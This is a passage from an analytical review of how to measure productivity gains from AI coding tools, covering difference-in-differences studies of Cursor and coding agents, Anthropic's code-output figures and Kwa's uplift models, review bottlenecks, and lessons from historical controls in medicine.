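The teams that got the tools went from 10 units to 18, a ratio of 1.8, but that includes the effect of everything else that changed that year. Comparing the two groups in the second year gives 18 / 12 = 1.5, but the teams with the tools were already ahead. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems. The teams without the tools gained 4 units, from 8 to 12, so the others would presumably have gained 4 without the tools as well and reached 14. They reached 18, so the AI effect is 18 / 14, or about 1.29.

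The word "presumably" stands for the parallel-trends assumption that, without the tools, both groups would have changed in the same way. The analyst still has to decide whether that means the same number of units or the same percentage. The teams without the tools gained 4 units, which was growth of half. If the others would also have grown by half, they would have reached 15, and the AI effect is 18 / 15 = 1.2. When the groups start at different levels, equal unit gains and equal percentage gains cannot both be the right assumption. Most studies of software work use logarithms, which assumes equal percentage growth. This is usually sensible, since a faster testing system saves more time for people who run more tests.

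When people adopt AI tools at different times, those who have not yet adopted them can serve as controls for those who have. He and colleagues did this at the company with the doubling target. But early adopters make bad controls for later ones if their gains are still growing. Suppose a late adopter goes from 10 units to 12 on getting the tools, and in the same month an early adopter, still learning, goes from 12 to 14. Subtracting one change from the other gives zero, although the tools helped both. Newer statistical methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who have not yet adopted the tools.

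### Open-source projects with and without AI

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*, applied the method to open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Teams can save instructions for Cursor in a file in their repository, so the file's date shows roughly when a project adopted the editor. They found 807 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 and compared them with 1,380 projects without such a file. To choose these controls, they estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor from six months of its history, including its activity and number of contributors, and picked projects with probabilities similar to the adopters'.

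In the first month after adopting Cursor, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had disappeared. Warnings from an automatic code checker increased by 30 per cent and a measure of how hard the code is to follow increased by 41 per cent, and both increases lasted. Further analysis suggests that the accumulated problems slowed later work.

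A simple before-and-after comparison would have caught the first month's burst of activity, but it could not have ruled out a busy season across GitHub. The control projects make that explanation unlikely. They do less to rule out a busy month in the project itself, because people often set up a new editor when they are about to start a large piece of work, and the burst would then partly reflect that work. The study also measured Cursor against current practice rather than against work without AI, since many control projects probably used older assistants, and some may have used Cursor without saving a configuration file.

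Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied the coding agents that came next. They dated adoption by the first pull request from an agent such as Codex, Devin or Claude Code, and most projects in the sample adopted in the spring and early summer of 2025. They split the projects by whether there were earlier traces of an AI code editor, and chose controls with the same history. The results are the average changes after adoption:

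| | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with agents | 401 | 117 |
| Control projects | 606 | 73 |
| Commits | +36 per cent | +3 per cent |
| Lines added | +77 per cent | −6 per cent |
| Code-checker warnings | +18 per cent | +19 per cent |
| Code complexity | +35 per cent | +43 per cent |

The right-hand column compares projects that added agents to their AI editors with projects that had only AI editors. It measures what the early agents added to tools already in use, so it does not show that AI was useless to those projects. The 3 per cent estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from a loss of about 14 per cent to a gain of about 23 per cent.

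The gains in the left-hand column may be too high because of how Agarwal and colleagues chose their sample. They kept only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents, so every project with agents stayed active after adopting them. The controls had no such requirement, and some may have become inactive. The month of adoption also includes at least one pull request by definition, which may explain part of the 111 per cent spike in commits that month.

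### Testing whether the trends were parallel

An analyst can check whether adopters and controls had parallel trends before adoption, but nobody can prove that the trends would have been parallel afterward without the tools. The usual check estimates the gap between the two groups for each month leading up to adoption. If the gap stays level, the groups were moving together. If it was already widening, the tools cannot have caused the part of the difference that arose before adoption, and may not have caused the rest.

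The agent study is an example of a partial failure. For warnings and complexity, the gaps in a few months before adoption were too large to be due to chance. In projects that already had an AI editor, complexity was above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request. Agarwal and colleagues found no sustained earlier trend but called these gaps concerning. The rises in complexity are therefore weaker evidence against agents than their size suggests.

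At the company with the doubling target, output was generally flat before adoption, and the output of later light and moderate AI users had followed the same pattern as that of people who never used it. The heaviest users' earlier output was at times well above and at times well below the comparison group's, though it did not climb as adoption approached. They also had by far the largest gains, about threefold, so this check of earlier output is least reassuring for the largest gains.

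A steady gap before adoption does not rule out another change that starts in the same month as the tools. If an engineer installs an agent in the week of joining an urgent project, for example, the gap beforehand would still be steady. He et al. checked for this and found that the gain grew as people used the tools more, which a single change of habits at the start would not explain. Busy months could still produce some of that pattern, because people may both use the tools more and get more done when they have more work.

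### When nobody is left without the tools

Difference-in-differences needs people who have not adopted AI, and there are fewer of them every month. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70 per cent of developers said they used AI every day. The 36 developers still working without AI at their company after February 2026 were a small group, and probably an unusual one. Someone who avoids the tools when the firm pays for them and has set a target may work on old code where the tools help little, or may write hardly any code. Their output is poor evidence of what an ordinary engineer would have produced without AI.

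The tools also affect the remaining non-users. After June 2025, 82 per cent of pull requests at the company got an automatic review, whether or not the author used AI. This may have sped up the non-users' work, which would make the measured effect of AI too small. But the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. If non-users waited longer for a colleague to review their code, other people's AI use reduced their output, and the measured effect is too large. Subtracting the change in non-users' output removes the effect of other changes in the period only if the tools did not affect that output.

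Once everyone has adopted AI tools, the method can still be used to compare people who get a new version with people who still have the old one. This helps a firm decide whether to upgrade, and the firm can set up the comparison by giving a new agent to half its teams two months before the rest. Each comparison measures the gain from one tool to the next. Multiplying these gains together would give the total gain over work without AI only if every one had been measured, and few firms measured the first ones.

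## From more code to more useful work: Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has no group of similar engineers working without AI, but it has records of its own code going back to 2021. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. Useful work has certainly risen by less. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate how much less, and his attempt shows which facts about a company an analyst needs to interpret a count of lines of code.

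### The code series

After four flat years, merged lines per engineer per day began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself and engineers no longer had to paste its suggestions into an editor. They climbed faster in 2026, as models worked alone for longer. Kwa gives the ratios for the quarters in between:

| Period | Code per person, 2021–2024 = 1 | Change on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
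| 2021–2024 | 1 | |
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 | |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 | 2.3 times |
| April–June 2026 | 8 | 1.4 times |

The baseline for the eightfold figure could be either 2024 or 2021–2025, since Anthropic gives both. Including 2025 raises the baseline. If output in 2025 averaged 1.6 times the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.12 times that level with each year counted equally, or 1.3 times if half of all the working days fell in 2025, as they might at a company growing this fast. Eight times that average would be about 9 or 10 times the 2024 level, so the ambiguity makes only a small difference.

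The essay also refers to "the typical engineer", which suggests a median. According to Kwa, the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, so a few people running many agents at once could account for much of the rise.

### Eight times and 45 times

Anthropic later reported a much larger figure. It applied to list its shares on 26 October with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and amended the document a week later. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the amended version, in which the company says the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

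It's unclear from the published wording whether this is the same measure. The essay counts merged lines, while the filing refers to a "volume" of contributed code without defining it in the quoted passage. The essay's chart divides by everyone who contributed in the previous twelve months, and the filing divides by engineers. If the filing leaves lawyers and salespeople out of the divisor but counts the code they now write with agents, that alone raises the ratio.

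The measure appears to have changed. A steady growth rate fitted to the three quarters in the table predicts about 16 for the third quarter of 2026, so 45 is nearly three times the trend. An estimate based on commits is similar. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of a company study from October, reports that commits per engineer had reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. If commits had stayed the same size, code per engineer would be about 2.5 × 5.1, or 13 times the base. Reaching 45 would require the average commit to have grown about three and a half times in under a year.

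The amount of code that Claude did not write also seems oddly large. In May 2026 Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80 per cent of merged lines. The remaining fifth of an eightfold output could be as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, and engineers are surely not typing more by hand than they did then. The company explains that its tracking misses some of Claude's work and that the remainder includes automatically generated files. In September Claude wrote over 90 per cent of contributions. The remaining tenth of a 45-fold output could be as much as 4.5 times the 2024 total, so the later count may include a great deal of generated material.

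None of this proves that the measures differ, because stronger models could have produced a real jump. But extrapolating from the rise from 8 to 45 isn't justified until Anthropic publishes figures for both quarters under one definition.

### What the staff estimated

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It also says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write.

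It also cites a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question was about the kinds of project they would have been working on regardless, in an attempt to keep the old mix of tasks.

Anthropic expects the true gain in March to have been somewhat lower than respondents reported, because many may not have thought hard about the definition and because METR found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's survey of technical workers for the same month, the median gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's researchers had a stronger model than most of those people and more practice with agents, so their gain was probably larger, but the two polls are too different to tell by how much.

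### A formula for the rest of the job

Kwa's analysis of July 2026 starts from the fact that researchers do more than write code. They also think, write, run experiments and talk to colleagues. Kwa treats a researcher's output, Y, as a combination of the two:

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that went on coding before the tools arrived. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function and use it as a default when something needs two inputs. If AI multiplies the code by R and leaves the other work as it was, the uplift is

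U = R^β

With half of working time spent on coding, β is 0.5, so an eightfold increase in code (R = 8) multiplies output by the square root of 8, or 2.83. Each of the three doublings in code raises output by only 41 per cent because the other half of the job has not doubled.

This is an estimate of what Kwa calls serial researcher uplift, meaning that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast. According to a note in the analysis, the assumptions and conclusion are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree.

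The uplift depends heavily on β. Kwa asked people what values they considered reasonable, chose roughly the median, 0.5, and keeps it fixed throughout, but admits to substantial uncertainty about it. If coding took 30 per cent of the time, the uplift would be 1.9. At 40 per cent it would be 2.3, and at 60 per cent 3.5. Any share below a third gives an uplift under 2. A company could probably estimate its 2024 share fairly well from old calendars and activity logs, but Anthropic has not published such an estimate.

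### How easily code replaces other work

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work is 1. This elasticity measures how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. When code becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to other work, people use about σ per cent more code relative to other work. At σ = 0, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At a very high σ, one can easily replace the other, as with butter and margarine.

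Nobody knows σ for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of values. Write g for the speedup per hour of coding. If people divide their time in the best way both before and after AI, then

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

R = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

An outsider sees R but not g. The second equation lets the analyst work back from one to the other.

When σ = 2, code is a good substitute, and the equations become U = (g + 1)/2 and g²/U = 8, which give g = 4.83 and U = 2.91. In a 40-hour week, a person who used to spend 20 hours coding now spends 33 hours coding and 7 on other work. They code at nearly five times the old speed, so they produce eight times the code.

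With σ = 0.5, code is a poor substitute for other work, and the uplift is 2.75. The same eightfold code output then requires a person to code 23 times as fast, because they now spend only 7 hours a week coding and the other 33 on the non-coding work that limits them.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5 per cent | 2.56 |
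| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 per cent | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 per cent | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 because a larger speedup has to go with code that adds less value, and the two effects nearly offset each other. If the speedup and the value of code had both been large, people would have produced far more than eight times the code, and if both had been small, far less.

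The close match is a coincidence. For values of σ near 1, the logarithm of U changes by roughly β(1 − β) × [(ln R)²/2 − ln R] for each unit of σ. The bracket is zero when ln R = 2, or R is about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8. For the filing's 45, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 with σ = 0.5, 6.7 with σ = 1 and 12.2 with σ = 2, and even the lowest of these would require people to code about 550 times as fast. If the 45 did use the same measure, an analyst would need to know σ to say anything useful about the uplift.

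The table also helps to rule out σ = 0.3, which would mean that Anthropic's staff code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5 per cent of their time on it. Few people would believe either figure. Kwa takes 0.5 as the lower limit. At σ = 0, an eightfold rise in code is impossible, because even infinitely fast coding could only free the coding half of the week for other work, and both kinds of output would double. A reader who replied to the analysis online pointed out that this argument assumes nobody writes code they don't need. If much of the code is waste, the amount of code could rise eightfold even at σ = 0.

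### Routine code and critical code

AI probably speeds up writing a plotting script more than changing the system that trains a new model, and the script is also worth less per line. Kwa therefore split code into low-stakes and high-stakes code, assuming that the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code.

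If people divided their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code before AI, total code rises eightfold when low-stakes coding becomes 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. People then spend only 26 per cent of their coding time on low-stakes code, but they still write about 12 times as many low-stakes lines as before and about 4 times as many high-stakes lines. Because most of the extra lines are low-stakes, the value of all the code rises 6.2-fold instead of eightfold. The square root of 6.2 gives an uplift of 2.49.

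| Share of coding time on low-stakes code before AI | Speedup, low-stakes | Speedup, high-stakes | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70 per cent | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50 per cent | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30 per cent | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

Kwa rejects shares below 30 per cent because they require speedups above 45, and shares above 90 per cent because researchers always had serious code to review and large experiments to set up. That leaves a range of 2.33 to 2.66, which is less certain than it looks. The cube root is a guess, and changing the assumption about how well the two kinds of code replace each other moves the result by 11 per cent either way at the top of the table and 17 per cent at the bottom.

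### Discounting for wordy code

All these versions assume that a line written in 2026 does as much as a line written in 2024. Kwa corrects for verbosity with the rough factor of 1.83 from METR's early-2025 trial. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase at the old density, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. The trial's confidence interval for the factor runs from 1.22 to 2.57, and the simple square-root formula gives uplifts of 2.6 and 1.8 at those two ends.

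Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count by more than about a factor of two. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the base, and the newer Claude models don't seem much wordier than Claude Opus, so the further rise from 2.5 to 8 must mostly have another cause. This is a fair argument about the models but a weaker one about the people using them. An engineer who merges three times as much code has less time to trim each change, as Kwa concedes, so the merged code could become more bloated even if the models' style stays the same.

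One reply put the excess at 50 to 100 per cent once the count includes superfluous tests and instruction files for agents. That would lower the simple estimate to between 2.0 and 2.3. Another reader proposed measuring the excess directly by collecting samples of AI-written and human-written code and having an AI delete as many lines as it could from each without changing what the program does. The difference between the shares deleted would show how much padding AI adds. Anthropic could run this test on its own repository in an afternoon, and the result would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate more than any refinement of the formulas.

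### How sound the other assumptions are

Like the bounds on uplift from a changed mix of tasks, the formulas hold only if people spend their time where it is most valuable. Kwa names convenience and company policy among the reasons they might not. Kwa assumes that researchers wouldn't waste their time and concludes that the extra code must be valuable. One reply pointed out that someone who assumes extra code can't be that valuable will conclude from the same figures that researchers are wasting time, and the line counts can't show which conclusion is right.

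The same reader objected more specifically that most of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code and Cowork, which makes sense for a company that wants customers but does little for research. Kwa accepts that if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research, research would speed up less. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the series separately for its research and product teams.

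The estimate is probably too low because it assumes that AI does nothing for the other half of the job. If AI made that half 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. In the quarter of the staff poll, code output was 5.8 times the base, which by itself gives an uplift of 2.4. For the uplift to reach the poll's median answer of 4, AI would also have had to make the other half about 2.8 times as productive.

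Anthropic selected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed models the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. So the models can sometimes improve on a researcher's bad decisions, but they are not yet a substitute for good judgement. In its April account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the acceleration was more in engineering execution than in research judgement.

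Changes in who contributes seem less important. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company study with the commit figures, found that Anthropic now hires a smaller share of junior technical staff. According to the Korean summary, juniors fell from 21 to 14 per cent of technical employees between March 2025 and June 2026. If a junior produces half as much as anyone else, that shift raises average output by about 4 per cent. The company also tripled in size within a year, and newcomers who are still settling in lower the average.

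Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as employees adopted the new tools. They compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, using fixed effects for each person and month, so new hires are unlikely to explain the rise. The researchers warn, though, that engineers did not adopt agents at random.

Even when the set of people is stable, applying the square-root formula to their mean increase in code gives a higher uplift than applying it to each person and averaging the results, if some people's output grew more than others'. If half the staff produced 3 times as much code and the other half 13 times as much, the mean increase would still be 8 times, but the average uplift would be 2.7 instead of 2.83. If nine in ten had not changed and one in ten produced 71 times as much, the average uplift would be 1.7.

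The remaining assumption, that the new code is worth as much as the old, is the most likely to fail. Kwa quotes an objection from a METR colleague, Nate Rush. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains after adjusting for that is of very low value, then real code output has risen about 2.7 times and the uplift is 1.6. A developer who replied to the analysis described this from experience, saying that agents had made many marginal changes easy enough to be worth making and let the team try out more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

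Wilmers and colleagues checked one aspect of quality by comparing code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the repository. The two kinds did not differ in how often people later deleted or reverted them. This is good evidence that agents' code isn't breaking more often, but poor evidence of its value, because a dashboard that nobody opens would also stay in the repository.

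METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined whether lines of code track the amount of work. For one technical staff member in January, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46 per cent of the variation in the estimated size, in minutes, of that day's tasks. Lines were therefore a useful but incomplete indicator of this person's work, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained.

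Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, and that only very large distortions could bring it below 2. The last claim is too strong, because applying the verbosity factor of 1.83 and setting the coding share at 40 per cent instead of 50 gives 1.8, and neither change is extreme. Gains on other work raise the figure, so an uplift of around 2 in the spring of 2026 is quite believable. But that estimate depends about as much on the assumptions as on the count of lines.

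### From faster researchers to faster research

An AI laboratory whose researchers work 2.83 times as fast does not improve its models 2.83 times as fast, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, the one behind Tadepalli's objection, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. If the amount of computing stays the same,

2.83^0.55 = 1.77

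With a fixed stock of chips, a researcher uplift of 2.5 makes research 1.66 times as fast. The verbosity discount lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08, which makes research 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5, which in the simple formula requires 12 times as much code.

This partly explains why Anthropic's estimate sounded so much lower. In April 2026 the company said that the acceleration from AI was well short of a sustained doubling of its overall progress. Code output of 5.8 times the base implies an uplift of 2.4 and research about 1.6 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement. Kwa thinks the two parties were estimating different things, though Anthropic has not published its method.

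The exponent of 0.55 is a judgement. An uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.5 times as fast with an exponent of 0.4, and more than twice as fast with 0.7. Whether a company reports crossing a threshold of two therefore depends partly on its view of how far chips limit its research.

Computing power is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by the same rule speeds up research by a factor of 1.6 a year without any help from AI tools. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would run about five times as fast as at the start, but AI's own contribution would only have reached a factor of two. That would just meet a threshold that counts only the AI-caused part, though someone worried about the pace of AI progress would care about the fivefold total.

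METR's November assessment, which attributed most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, was close to Kwa's 1.77. But METR was describing October, which weakens the agreement. If output per engineer, measured in comparable code, had reached 45 times the base by then, the same formulas would put research at 2.9 times its old speed, near the top of the range that METR's staff thought possible.

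### Review becomes the bottleneck

Some of the missing speed has been lost to waiting for people. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) reports that Fiona Fung, who manages the teams behind Claude Code and Cowork, said on a podcast in June 2026 that "coding is no longer the bottleneck". Anthropic's essay names human code review as one of the new bottlenecks and explains it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

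A change might once have taken ten hours, with six for writing the code, two for review and two for testing and release. If writing becomes eight times as fast, the change takes 4.75 hours and the whole process is 2.1 times as fast. Even if writing took no time at all, the process would be only 2.5 times as fast. Combining the eightfold writing speedup with halved review time would make it 2.7 times as fast. Once writing takes only 0.75 hours, cutting an hour from review saves more time than any further improvement in the coding agent could.

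Reviewers also have more to read. An engineer who used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' code would need 32 hours to read eight times as much at the same speed. Reading 45 times as much would take 180 hours, which is more than there are in a week. People are therefore reading a smaller share of the code, reading it faster, or leaving the review to machines.

Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful to a human reviewer, but the automated review would still have missed about two-thirds of those bugs.

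The shortage of attention extends beyond code. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

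Some employees respond by building tools, such as dashboards, to keep track of their agents, and the code for these tools adds to the lines per engineer. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that in a sample of 2,000 summaries of staff chats with Claude, the share about managing agents, such as writing their instructions or monitoring their work, rose from 10 to 22 per cent.

The extra meetings and the waiting agents suggest that code and other work are poor substitutes, with σ below 1, although a company that triples in size would hold more meetings anyway. Kwa suggested estimating σ by measuring how staff now divide their time, and Anthropic has the calendars and session logs to do it. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Review could continue to slow work without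 becoming a hard limit if automated reviewers improve as fast as the agents whose code they check.

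## Checking a comparison with the past against stronger evidence

Doctors compared new treatments with the records of earlier patients long before software firms compared engineers with their predecessors. Researchers also tested many of those treatments in randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups differ in other ways only by luck. Medicine therefore has evidence on how inaccurate comparisons with the past are. Software has fewer randomised trials of AI tools, and most of them tested tools that are now old.

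### Earlier patients as controls

*Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) compared 50 randomised trials of six treatments with 56 trials of the same treatments that used earlier patients as the comparison group (historical controls). The new treatment did better than the comparison group in 44 of the 56 historical trials (79 per cent) but in only 10 of the 50 randomised ones (20 per cent).

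Treated patients fared about equally well in randomised trials and in trials that compared them with earlier patients. The results differed because the earlier patients had done worse than the untreated patients in randomised trials. In an output ratio, this corresponds to a sound present rate and a standard rate that is too low. Adjusting for known differences between patients, where the records allowed it, changed little.

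The gap between 79 and 20 per cent somewhat overstates the bias, because Sacks and colleagues counted how many trials reached a positive result, and a randomised trial with few patients can miss a real benefit. But the statistician Altman also called comparing successive series of patients in the same hospital seriously flawed, because nobody can fully remove the effects of other things that changed in between.

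Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) measured the size of this bias in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*. Before a randomised trial starts, its planners use past results to predict how patients on the standard treatment will fare, so that they know how many patients to recruit. Moroz and colleagues reasoned that researchers without a randomised control group would have used the same past results as their baseline. They compared prediction with outcome for 48 treatment questions in childhood cancer. In 34 of the 47 control groups, patients did better than predicted, and the average difference was 3.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 7.0). The median new treatment was 2.0 points better than the real control group, but 6.5 points better than the prediction.

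Some planners may have made cautious predictions, so past records may not account for the whole gap. A doctor also couldn't correct for the gap by subtracting 3.8 points each time, because individual control groups did anywhere from 23 points worse than predicted to 34 points better.

The likely causes have close parallels in software. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* lists changes in the patients, improvements in ordinary care, and more sensitive diagnosis, which adds milder cases to each recorded stage of a disease. A software firm has the same problem if its "medium" tickets now include easier jobs than before.

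The bias in childhood cancer was modest when expressed as a ratio. The median new treatment reduced the rate of events such as relapse or death by 9 per cent against the real control group and by 22 per cent against the prediction, which inflates the effect by a factor of about 1.17. A bias that small would hardly matter to a firm with an output ratio of 3.2. But Moroz and colleagues compared patients with the same diagnosis and counted outcomes, such as survival, whose meaning barely changes over the years. A comparison of lines of code has neither advantage, so the bias in software could easily be larger.

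Weaker study designs sometimes give results similar to those of stronger ones. *Using Multiple Types of Studies in Systematic Reviews of Health Care Interventions* found 49 studies that compared randomised with non-randomised controlled trials. The results were similar in 26, clearly different in 17 and mixed in six. Not all of these non-randomised trials were comparisons with the past. *How study design affects outcomes in comparisons of therapy* (Colditz, Miller and Mosteller, 1989) examined 113 medical reports from 1980 and found that the average gain from a new therapy was similar across study designs, except that non-randomised trials with sequential assignment to therapy showed larger gains.

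### When an old control group is good enough

The statistician Stuart Pocock set out six conditions for an acceptable historical control group in 1976. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, reprint them, and each has an equivalent in a software firm:

| Pocock's condition | Equivalent for engineers |
|---|---|
| The earlier group had a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one that the present controls get | Earlier engineers worked with known ordinary tools and no AI |
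| The earlier group comes from a recent study with the same entry requirements | The earlier group is recent, and the firm hired to the same standard |
| The methods of evaluation are the same | The firm counts output by the same rules |
| Important patient characteristics have a similar distribution | Experience and skills are similar |
| The same organisation ran both studies, with largely the same investigators | The firm and most of its managers are the same |
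| Nothing else suggests that results would differ | No other sign of a difference, such as much faster hiring |

The example in the last row follows Pocock's own, that faster recruitment of patients may mean doctors now select them differently. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, so it would have to explain why the same doesn't apply to its engineers.

A software firm in late 2026 can hardly meet both of the first two conditions, because a recent baseline includes many AI users and a 2021 baseline is five years old. The two Japanese classes that Kataoka and colleagues compared meet most of the conditions in the table, since the course, instructors and counting method stayed the same, but most of the earlier class used ChatGPT.

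Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* that Pocock wanted to combine earlier patients with a randomised control group, not to replace it, and this is partly why his conditions are strict. Hatswell and colleagues relax the test by turning it into ten questions about topics such as dates, setting, entry rules and outcome measures. The answers help an analyst decide whether to adjust the old data, give them less weight or discard them.

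### Effects too large for bias to explain

Some treatments work so obviously that they don't need a control group. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother blew into the child's mouth while someone held the other nostril shut, and the bead came out. If this took ten seconds and the bead had not moved for the previous two hours, 720 ten-second periods had passed without progress. Glasziou and colleagues count the absence of progress as half a success, to avoid dividing by zero, and get a rate ratio of 1 / (0.5 / 720), or 1,440.

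They looked for a series of cases, because people tend to report successes and a single success is weak evidence that the trick will work for the next child. It had worked for 15 of the 19 children in the series they found.

One proposed rule of thumb is to trust a non-randomised comparison when chance would produce so large a difference less than one time in a hundred and the rate ratio is above 10. Simulations suggest that a confounder would need implausibly strong links with both the treatment and the outcome to produce ratios beyond about 5 to 10. Non-randomised evidence badly misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, and in both cases the ratio was only about 2.

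GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, has looser criteria. According to *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, reviewers may raise the rating of a rigorous observational study by one level if the risk at least doubles or halves, and by two levels if it changes at least fivefold.

The doubling at the customer-support company, the 3.2 for student projects and Anthropic's 8 are all below 10. Anthropic's later figure of 45 is above it, though the company seems to have changed the measure. The count of solved mathematics problems is also above 10, at 16 times the best earlier year, and the problems did not change.

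A reader should be careful about applying either rule to lines of code. Both rules address confounding and assume that the outcome means the same thing on both sides of the comparison. That is true of deaths, but a tool that writes twice as many lines for the same function doubles the ratio without any confounding in the medical sense. Passing the threshold also shows only that a treatment has some effect. Glasziou and colleagues accept that confounding may still have contributed to the size of the effect, and a firm usually wants to know that size.

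How predictable the outcome is without treatment can matter more than the ratio. Jahanshahi and colleagues found 45 products that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2000 and 2019, in selected areas of medicine, partly on comparisons with patients outside the trial. Most were for rare diseases, and 39 had an objective main outcome, such as survival. One was Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. Infants with this form of the disease die or need permanent ventilation by the age of two without treatment. About 90 per cent of treated children were alive without ventilation, compared with 25 per cent of 23 earlier patients. That ratio of 3.6 is well below 10, but the agency could predict what would have happened without the drug. Nobody can predict software output that well. In the student projects, the median size rose by 60 per cent between two classes that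 both came before ChatGPT.

The approvals also show how hard it is to choose a historical control group without bias. For Defitelio, a drug for a liver complication of stem-cell transplants, reviewers narrowed 6,867 earlier patients down to 123 and then to 32. They made the last cut after an early analysis showed that the larger group survived far better than published studies suggested. They may have had good medical reasons, and independent reviewers chose the patients without knowing their outcomes, but changing the baseline after seeing results gives readers reason to doubt the comparison. The comparison for Crysvita, a drug for an inherited form of rickets, was done more carefully. The same radiologist scored the X-rays of treated children and earlier patients without knowing which were which. A firm could similarly have engineers rate a mix of old and new pull requests with the dates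 removed.

Several of the researchers behind this review worked for BioMarin, which sells drugs for rare diseases, and they want regulators to accept such evidence more readily.

### Copilot at three companies

The largest randomised evidence on AI coding tools comes from their first generation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments that Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was still an autocomplete tool. Microsoft and Accenture randomly chose which developers could use Copilot and which had to wait. The manufacturer invited everyone within six weeks, in random order. The data cover 4,867 developers.

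Many developers who could use Copilot did not. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of invited developers signed up, and the share did not pass 40 per cent until the company sent reminders in February 2023. The control group got access that April because its members had started asking for the tool, so the two groups' use of Copilot differed greatly for only a short time.

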